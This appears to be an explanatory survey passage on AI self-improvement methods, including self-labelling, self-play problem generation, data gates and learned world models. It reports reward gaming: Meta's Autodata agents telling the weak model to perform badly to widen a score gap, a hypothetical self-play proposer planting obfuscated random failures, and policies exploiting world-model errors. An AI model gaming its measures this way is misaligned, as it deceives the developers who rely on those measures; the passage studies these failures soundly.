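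A model's answers are likely to share errors when it has learned a common misconception or keeps returning to the same few problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the most frequent answer can reflect a systematic bias. Rewarding that answer makes it more common, which increases its majority in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to break this cycle by checking answers with outside tools, while *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still describes the field as lacking a formal framework for predicting when these labels are reliable.

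### Training the judge

A judge's errors also limit systems that revise their work. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to hard mathematics problems while a second copy, the judge, accepted or rejected them and explained what was wrong. The first copy revised rejected solutions for up to 20 rounds. The scores given by an untrained judge rose over the rounds, while the solutions' accuracy stagnated.

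Their remedy is to train the judge to give the feedback it would give if it could see a reference solution, since errors are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. This applies the self-distillation described in the previous section to criticism.

On problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, its final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored 17.8% without a judge. Training the judge helped much more on science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, where it scored 1.5% alone, 2.1% with the untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one. Training the judge only to tell right solutions from wrong ones helped little, perhaps because a verdict doesn't locate the mistake.

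Criticism can also improve the writer permanently. Wu and Raghunathan further trained a model that had stopped gaining from ordinary reinforcement learning, this time using the judge's comments on its attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy without the judge rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same class of mathematics problems. The same amount of additional ordinary training brought no gain.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on the trained judge. Over all the mathematics problems, including ones that Qwen3-8B never solved before, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the writer criticized itself, and to 31.2% with the trained judge. The method replaces people who would grade criticism, but in both cases the reward still depended on a known correct answer.

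*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trains a model on solutions that the model itself accepts, so it needs no reference solutions. In most settings, this worked better than using the same check only when answering test questions, and the trained model needed just one answer per question.

### Does a better model label better?

Self-labelling can become recursive only if improvements in the model also improve its labels. Wu and Raghunathan ran a small test of this by keeping the writer fixed and comparing two judges, neither trained to judge. One was the original Qwen3-8B, and the other was a version that reinforcement learning had made much better at solving the problems. The better solver was only slightly more useful as a judge. Training to judge mattered more than size, since the original writer reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter judge and 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter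 one.

Results are more favorable on general writing tasks. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards a model for answers to which a separate model assigns high probability. This method matched DPO trained on preference labels for the same prompts, and the trained model was better when the scoring model was more capable. But the gain may come from distilling the scoring model.

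One labeller can also be more useful than another that is nearly as accurate. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original, unchanged model were nearly as accurate as votes from the model being trained, but produced far less of the right update. Labels may therefore need to adapt to the mistakes the model is currently making.

Segment Anything shows a labelling loop that got faster as its models improved, but Meta did not test the effect of replacing an earlier SAM with a later one as the labeller. The loop also moved on to harder images, so its history can't separate the effect of a better labeller from the effect of the change in task.

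The ability to judge research is much harder to measure, and any system that chooses its own experiments would need it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the TASTE benchmark to track progress on work that has no verifier. It tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so even the model's advantage over guessing is uncertain.

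## Can a model set its own training problems?

Training on checked answers or automatic labels still requires a supply of problems. In self-play, a system supplies its own problems or opponents, so its practice can get harder as it improves.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the classic example. Starting from only the rules, it learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself. The rules determine who has won, so the reward is always exact. Self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength, which matters because a player learns little from games it always wins or always loses. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player must fix the weaknesses its opponent exploits to keep winning.

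One copy of a language model (the proposer) can set open-ended problems for another (the solver). But nothing guarantees that a proposed problem has a correct answer, suits the solver's ability or differs from earlier ones. The proposer may also earn high rewards for problems that don't improve the solver. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu and colleagues, found that most studies stay with subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

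### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Two systems from 2025 were designed to train without outside problems. In Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and others, one model acts as both proposer and solver. In one kind of task, the proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0. The reward is therefore highest for problems that are hard but not impossible for the solver.

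R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and others, trains two copies of a model and doesn't need programs. The solver's most common answer serves as the label, and the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repeating questions. Without the penalty, its reward is 1 if half of the solver's attempts match the label and 0.2 if 90% do. But p here measures agreement, not accuracy, so a question that the solver always gets wrong in the same way counts as easy.

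Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, doubt that such systems can improve very much. They argue that someone who could learn only from a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python, but would never learn what real software projects contain. The rules of Python don't determine how a payroll system works in the way that the rules of chess determine which moves are good. The proposer can't supply the missing facts either, because it starts with the same knowledge as the solver.

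### Problems from outside material

SPICE, a 2025 system by Bo Liu and others, gives the proposer a document from a large corpus. The proposer writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text, so the label doesn't depend on the solver's opinion. The proposer's reward depends on how much the solver's results vary. If the solver is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and a valid question earns

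exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.28 when p is 0.9.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. In the resulting method, R-Few, the proposer sees up to five human-labelled examples before writing a question, and the solver trains on generated and human-labelled questions of medium difficulty. The human-labelled examples come from 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions, while General-Reasoner, a comparison model, trained on all of it.

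| Average score on nine benchmarks | 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Outside material helped at both model sizes, but the smaller differences are uncertain because the team took the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from the SPICE paper. Some gains are also narrow. Almost a third of R-Zero's improvement on the smaller model came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the score rose from 72.6 to 90.6.

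Outside material probably helps partly because it keeps the questions varied. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on distinct pairs of neighboring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions remained stable in length and variety.

Larger models also write questions with little variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each without examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0, compared with 29.1 for a method that drew on a whole dataset of example instructions.

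### Breaking and repairing real software

In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues train a single 32-billion-parameter model both to break programs and to repair them, using real software projects as outside material. The model receives each project's code in runnable form, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

As the proposer, the model explores the project and works out how to test it. It then creates a bug by deleting code or undoing past changes. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, so that the bug resembles real ones that a project's tests miss.

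Automatic checks then decide whether the bug is usable. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail on the broken code. Some of the failures must disappear when the tests are weakened, which confirms that the bug is hidden. The system also restores each altered file in turn, leaving the others broken. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug, and the system rejects the proposal.

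As the solver, the model sees the broken code and the test changes it must satisfy, but no description in ordinary language. The system erases the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code. When the solver submits a repair, the system restores the original test files, in case the solver has tampered with them, and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.

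A failed repair leaves the program broken in a new way, and the system can use the broken program as another problem. Wei and colleagues call these problems higher-order bugs. They resemble mistakes that developers make while writing code, whereas bugs made by deleting code mostly require rewriting the missing code from scratch. The system doesn't turn failed repairs of higher-order bugs into further bugs, because those would be more likely to duplicate existing ones.

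The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

With α = 0.8, solve rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 earn 0.55, 0.10 and −0.35. The formula seems to favor bugs that are almost impossible to fix, but the system typically estimates s from only eight attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward for a valid bug is

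1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term reflects the risk that all eight attempts fail. The expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26, meaning that the solver fixes the bug about a quarter of the time.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model also beat a baseline trained on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play problems never did, so the model had learned more than the format of the self-play problems.

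The difficulty reward contributed little to this success. A proposer rewarded only for passing the checks led to almost the same results, probably because a solve rate based on eight attempts is noisy and doesn't show why a bug was hard. The instructions for creating bugs mattered more. When the team told the model only to introduce a bug, it tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less.

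A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play also did worse than the full system. But it had no practice creating bugs either, so the result doesn't show whether the newer bugs were better training problems. The evidence that training the proposer helps is clearer in R-Few, where keeping the proposer fixed lowered the larger model's average mathematics score from 71.0 to 68.0.

### When the proposer wins

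Unlike a chess player, a proposer could stay ahead of an equally capable opponent forever. Wei and colleagues describe a proposer that plants code that fails at random, with the probability that maximizes the proposer's reward. It then makes the whole program so hard to read that the solver can't find the fault. The proposer earns the maximum reward, but the solver learns nothing.

A simpler strategy is to vary one kind of problem. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves. The problems stay at the right difficulty, but the solver practises only multiplication.

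Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on large, varied collections of real material and keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions. This makes collapse less likely, but it also limits how much the proposer can improve, and recursive self-improvement would require a better proposer.

### The data gate

Bad problems can ruin training even when the proposer isn't producing them strategically. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the reward with that of the data gate, the rule that decides which generated problems enter the training set. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and predict their output. With the gate on, a problem was admitted only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter.

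The rewards were based either on the program's real output (grounded) or on the model's own answers (intrinsic). The intrinsic solver reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The intrinsic proposer reward measured difficulty against the output that the proposer claimed was correct. The team repeated the experiment with a small artificial language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number.

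| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
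| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run that used the gate learned and all the others collapsed, whatever the rewards. Without the gate, even a grounded reward failed because the training set filled with programs whose output can vary between runs, for example with random ordering, so the "correct" answer is partly a matter of chance. This can't happen in the artificial language, where runs with a grounded solver reward stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate.

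The intrinsic solver reward fails for a different reason. Each attempt earns the share of attempts that give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. If 10 of the 16 attempts give the right answer, each of them earns 0.625, but if all 16 give the same wrong answer, each earns 1. In both Python runs that combined this reward with an open gate, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0 after about 200 steps.

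Without the gate, an intrinsic solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the real outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. The solver is rewarded for agreement whether or not the shared answer is right, so the proposer's access to the real outputs doesn't help it.

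This explanation seems incomplete, because the runs with the gate also used clean programs and didn't collapse. The paradox is also only about how fast the runs collapsed, since both Python runs ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy.

A gate that lets through some failing programs can do damage that is hard to notice. With intrinsic rewards for both roles, admitting 5% of the programs that failed the gate raised the gap between reward and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test of Python outputs hardly changed (0.668 instead of 0.674). That test accuracy was 0.651 when 20% were admitted and 0.004 when 40% were. At 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

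The gate prevents collapse but doesn't sustain learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training set, mainly because few were still at a suitable difficulty for the solver. Progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, when the solver had exhausted the stored problems. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

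### Writing whole environments

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have one model both write complete environments and practise in them as the agent. Each environment is a Python program that tracks a state, responds to the agent's actions and calculates a reward. A simple example is a word-guessing game that gives feedback after each guess.

The designer also writes a hint that should help the agent without giving away the answer. Its reward is based on

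r = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one environment about audio, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference (r) of 0.35. The difference is close to zero if the agent has already mastered the task or can't do it even with help. It counts for 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% depends on whether the agent wins about half the time.

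SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. Training the same model on a fixed collection of hand-built environments, some of which can adjust their difficulty, raised the average to 53.0. SPADE's gains were largest on generated puzzles, including 18.3 points on mathematical puzzles, but scores on the two competition mathematics benchmarks rose by only about a point each.

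The team also removed or replaced parts of the system.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.3 |
| Without documents for the designer | 53.5 |
| Without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Without designer training or memory | 40.5 |

A designer that adapted to the agent worked better than a fixed set of problems from a stronger model. But the GPT-5.5 version also lacked the memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. Each version's score comes from its best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so all of these scores are probably somewhat too high. The documents again kept the problems varied. Without them, the designer once produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

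The designer changed during training. In the main run, the share of physics environments that revealed the necessary formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5%, although the designer's instructions stayed the same. Swapping an early designer with a late one could show whether the designer had become a better improver, but the comparisons above are between whole training runs. People wrote the reinforcement-learning rule that updates both roles, and SPADE doesn't modify it.

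### Help from a teacher

Many generated problems are too hard for the solver to learn from. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 63 generated software bugs, with four attempts at each. The model failed all four attempts on 47 bugs and succeeded in all four on three. These 50 bugs (79.4%) give the model no signal under GRPO, because all four attempts earn the same reward. A separate teacher model solved 17 of the 47 failed bugs at least once.

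SWE-growth uses the teacher's successes in two stages. If the student fails every attempt at a problem and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its own, the student first trains on the teacher's repairs. The student then tries the problems again and trains with GRPO on those it now sometimes solves, but less often than the teacher. The model that creates the bugs earns a reward when a bug is useful for either stage, so the kinds of bugs that earn a reward change as the student improves.

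Starting from 101 real software issues, SWE-growth raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Adding teacher repairs to self-play without this selection gave 29.9%, and ordinary distillation on more than 6,500 tasks gave 30.8%. On a separate test of command-line tasks, SWE-growth raised the student's score from 11.0% to 17.2%, while distillation lowered it to 9.8%.

Liang and colleagues also ran their own version of Self-play SWE-RL with the same student, which gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. Wei and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.8 points, but they used a different model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and so may have had more room to improve.

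A teacher model doesn't have to be better overall than its student. In another experiment, the teacher solved 192 of 688 tasks and the student 195. After one round of training, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither had solved before. Some of those 25 may be luck, since a model's successes vary from run to run. The gains also leveled off as the number of starting issues grew. The score on SWE-bench Pro was 32.0% with 101 issues, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000.

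### An agent that revises its own recipe

The proposers so far learn to write better problems, but people design the procedure around them. Meta's *Autodata*, published in April 2026, describes an agent that can also rewrite part of that procedure. The agent reads a computer science paper and has a model write a question and a grading rubric. A weak model and a strong model then answer the question, and a judge scores the answers. If the question doesn't separate the two models well enough, the agent reviews what went wrong and requests a new one.

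*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for this inner loop, which accepts a question only if the strong model scores at least 0.65, the weak model scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average. Most rejected questions were too easy. Early questions tended to ask for general summaries, while later ones required reasoning specific to the source paper.

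The team trained one copy of the weak model on 1,300 of the agent's questions and another on the same number of questions from a single prompt. On a test made from single-prompt questions, the weak model scored 0.630 before training, 0.727 after training on single-prompt questions, and 0.774 after training on the agent's questions. On a harder test made from the agent's questions, the scores were 0.366, 0.500 and 0.632, respectively.

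The same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, graded answers during training and scored the tests, so some of the gain could reflect its preferences. Detailed rubrics reduce this risk. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracies ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric and from 64% to 84% with one.

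In an outer loop, Kimi-K2.6 reads records of failed attempts, looks for recurring problems, and edits the agent's code and instructions. The system keeps an edit only if the new version more often produces questions that separate the weak and strong models. Over 233 iterations it accepted 126 edits, and the success rate rose from 12.8% to 42.4%.

This changes the improver directly, though not the parameters of the model that runs it. But the success rate measures how often the questions separate two models, not how much a student learns from them. The loop also selected its edits using the same 25 papers that were used to measure progress, so the success rate on new papers could be lower, even though the team averaged repeated evaluations to reduce noise.

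Meta reports that agents also sometimes manipulated the measure, for example by telling the weak model in its prompt to perform badly. This widens the gap between the models without improving the question. The team has only partly fixed the cheating. Some questions also depended too heavily on particular numbers from a paper. The team argues that people should stay involved in creating data because data matter so much for a model's abilities and safety.

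## How does a learned world model produce experience to train on?

In SPADE, a language model wrote new environments as programs. A world model instead learns from recorded experience how an existing environment behaves. This is useful when real practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, as it often is with robots.

### State, action, dynamics and reward

At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, which contains everything needed to predict what comes next. The policy chooses an action aₜ. The dynamics f determine the next state, and the reward function r gives the action a score:

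sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)  and  rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ)

If chance plays a part, f gives a probability for each possible next state. A world model learns approximations of f and usually of r. A single observation may not reveal the whole state. For example, one video frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes models that infer the state from the history of observations and actions.

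Training adjusts the policy to maximize its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

### From Dyna to Dreamer 3

Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990. In this method, an agent learned both from real steps and from steps predicted by its own model. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces current methods back to Dyna.

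In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress the frames, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A policy with about 1,000 parameters then trained only on these predictions. In the real game it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task.

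Unlike AlphaZero, DeepMind's MuZero doesn't need to be given the rules of a game. Its model predicts only quantities that matter for planning, such as rewards, instead of reproducing the whole environment.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dreamer 3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Dreamer 3's training loop has five steps.

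1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the system stores the observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on these records. It learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. The policy then responds to the predicted state, and so on for 16 steps. This sequence is an imagined rollout.
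4. The policy is updated so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more probable.
5. The updated policy acts in the real environment again, which supplies new records.

In Dreamer 3, these steps run at the same time. The rollouts consist of compressed states, so the system doesn't have to generate images while training the policy.

A third network, the critic, estimates the value v of the rewards that would follow the end of a rollout. A simple estimate of the return is then

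r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₅ + γ¹⁶v(s₁₆)

Dreamer 3 uses a weighted mixture of such estimates for different lengths. Its discount is 0.997, so if every step earned the same reward, the first 16 steps would supply less than 5% of the return and the critic's estimate would supply the rest. The policy therefore still takes distant rewards into account when rollouts are short, but it depends heavily on the critic to estimate them.

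Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on the video game Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without human examples. A player must make a series of tools before mining a diamond. The interface made this somewhat easier by listing the agents' items and simplifying the commands for making tools.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 learns without acting in the real environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play recorded by paid contractors. The recordings include video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events in the game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond.

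Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict video. One part compresses each frame, and another generates the next compressed frame from random noise, based on earlier frames and actions. Generating each frame takes four passes through the network, compared with 64 or more for typical models of this kind, so the world model runs as fast as the game on a single GPU. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model, a person could complete 5, and the model tended to add large structures that the player had not built.

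In the second phase, the system learns to predict rewards and to copy the contractors' actions. The event log records when a player completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a pickaxe, and each completion counts as a reward. Players succeed in half of the recordings used in this phase, so the world model could easily learn to predict success too often. To prevent this, the team trains the video predictions only on an ordinary sample of play. They also hide the current task from the part of the network that makes these predictions, so that it can't predict a diamond merely because the policy's task is to find one.

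In the third phase, the policy trains on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations. The video model stays fixed, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the behavior it copied.

The team then tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds. The table shows how often each agent obtained an item, in percent.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
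|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that copies human play | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying the contractors, starting from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Copying, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Copying, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice added | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The diamond result was the first of its kind, but it amounts to seven games. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that imagined practice helps. Practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time in successful games from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The world model also helped before any imagined practice, because learning to predict video gave the policy a much better starting point than learning from scratch.

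Dreamer 4 needed about 100 times less data than VPT, which had used the same kind of recordings plus 270,000 hours of web video. It needed no less than Dreamer 3, which played for about 1,400 hours, but none of Dreamer 4's training data came from its own play.

Most of the training video doesn't need recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions kept 85% of the benefit of full action data on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. With 10 hours of actions, they kept 53% and 75%. This test measured the accuracy of the predicted video, not the skill of a policy trained on it.

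The world model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. The agent also followed a fixed list of subgoals on the way to the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

### How far can the predicted return be wrong?

Timor and colleagues derive a limit on how much a policy's return in the world model can differ from its return in the real environment. They separate reward errors from dynamics errors. Let ε be the largest error in any predicted reward, and δ the largest error in any predicted next state, given the correct current state and action.

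The limit also depends on how sensitive the environment and the policy are to small changes. If two states are a distance g apart, the policy's actions in them differ by at most Pg, where P is the policy constant. If the state and action together change by g, the next state changes by at most Fg and the reward by at most Rg, where F and R are the dynamics and reward constants.

Now run the same policy from the same starting state in both the real environment and the model.

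1. Suppose that after t steps the real and imagined states are gₜ apart. The policy's actions then differ by at most Pgₜ, so state and action together differ by at most (1 + P)gₜ.
2. Even perfect dynamics could turn this into a gap of cgₜ, where c = F(1 + P). The model adds a new error of up to δ. Hence gₜ₊₁ ≤ cgₜ + δ, and since the first gap is zero, gₜ ≤ δ(1 + c + c² + … + cᵗ⁻¹).
3. The reward at step t can be wrong for two reasons. The reward model contributes an error of up to ε, and scoring the wrong state and action contributes up to R(1 + P)gₜ.
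4. Discounting and adding up the reward model's errors gives ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). For the dynamics, a new error can arise at every step, which again gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Each error first affects the reward one step later, which gives a factor of γ. It then carries forward, multiplied by γc at every further step, which gives 1/(1 − γc).

The difference in return is therefore at most

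ε/(1 − γ) + γR(1 + P)δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γc))

provided that γc is less than 1.

For example, let γ = 0.9, P = 0.5, R = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01. The reward term is 0.1. If F is 0.5, then c is 0.75, the dynamics term is about 0.42 and the total is about 0.52. If F is 0.7, then c is 1.05, the dynamics term is about 2.45 and the total is about 2.55. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so the same small model errors can make the predicted return wrong by a quarter of the maximum. Above F = 0.74, the formula gives no limit.

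The risk of long rollouts depends on the constant c. When c is 0.75, old errors shrink and the gap between the real and imagined states never exceeds 0.04. When c is 1.05, existing errors grow by up to 5% per step and each step adds a new one, so the gap can reach 0.13 after 10 steps and 2.1 after 50.

The limit describes the worst case. Timor and colleagues checked it in 525 artificial test cases without random events. It held in all of them, but it was too high by a median factor of about 65. In a few cases the actual difference almost equaled the limit, so dividing the formula by 65 would make the limit too low there.

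The team also found that, in a small artificial environment, ten times more data reduced the squared error of the rewards by a factor of nine, but that of the dynamics by a factor of only 1.3. This is probably because a reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. The dynamics are therefore probably harder to get right, and their errors, unlike those in the rewards, build up.

### Why a policy finds the errors

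The formula uses the largest error anywhere, which developers usually can't measure. They can measure the average error on recorded experience, but a policy in training doesn't stay close to that experience. Suppose a model of a building is right about everything except one wall, which it predicts a robot can walk through. The recordings contain few collisions with that wall, so the model's average error is tiny. But a policy trained in the model to reach the other side quickly will learn to walk into the wall every time.

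This is model exploitation, and it happened in the fireball game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that some policies moved in ways that made fireballs disappear, but only in the model. Raising a setting called the temperature made the model's predictions more random. The table shows the average number of time steps survived, out of a possible 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
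|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | Not applicable | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, so almost any policy got a nearly perfect score. In the real game, these policies did slightly worse than random play. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn. The score inside the model didn't show which temperature was best, so the team had to test the policies in the real game.

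In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a world model exploitable if one policy earns a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. They prove that this is almost unavoidable when a policy can change gradually in any direction. The direction of change that raises the return fastest can differ between the model and the real environment. Wherever it does, some small change to the policy raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality.

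The reversals may be too small to matter, so the team also calculated how far ahead a policy can safely plan. Let q be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and reversals of up to one full reward are acceptable, the safe horizon is

H = 1 + 1/√q

A policy with discount γ has a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Even in the worst case, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability is safe for a horizon of 11 steps, and one that misplaces 0.01% is safe for 101. Extending the horizon tenfold therefore requires a model about 100 times more accurate. Dreamer's discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of 333 steps, so its model would have to misplace less than about 0.0009% of the probability to have the same guarantee. Dreamer succeeds without it, which suggests that typical tasks tolerate much more model error than the worst case does.

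Exploitation can also be slight. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so errors had little time to build up.

A fixed world model fails most often in situations that only the updated policy reaches, so another remedy is to collect new data there. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot-training system, World-VLA-Loop, that feeds the updated policy's experience back into the world model.

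### Random errors and systematic ones

Imagined rollouts take little compute, so averaging over many of them is a practical way to reduce the effect of random errors in the reward. Timor and colleagues prove that if each reward is equally likely to be too high or too low, the policy's average update stays correct, and the extra variance from these errors is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

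Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, or bias. With K rollouts, the expected squared error of the update is

V/K + B²

where V is the variance of the update from a single rollout and B measures how strongly the bias pushes the policy in a wrong direction. If V = 1 and B = 0.1, going from 100 rollouts to 10,000 reduces the total from 0.02 to 0.0101, and no number of rollouts can bring it below 0.01. A bias that is the same for all behavior does no harm in rollouts of fixed length, because it favors no action over another.

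Most of a learned reward model's errors are harmful because they are systematic. The model gives the same wrong score each time the same situation comes up, so more rollouts repeat the mistake rather than average it out. With automatic labels, too, random errors largely cancelled out, but errors that followed a shared rule did not.

### What a world model adds to self-improvement

A world model trained on a fixed set of recordings can generate any number of imagined rollouts, using computation instead of real actions. But the rollouts contain no information about the environment beyond what was in the recordings and in any pretrained parts of the model. For example, if nobody in the recordings opened a certain door, whatever the model generates behind it is a guess.

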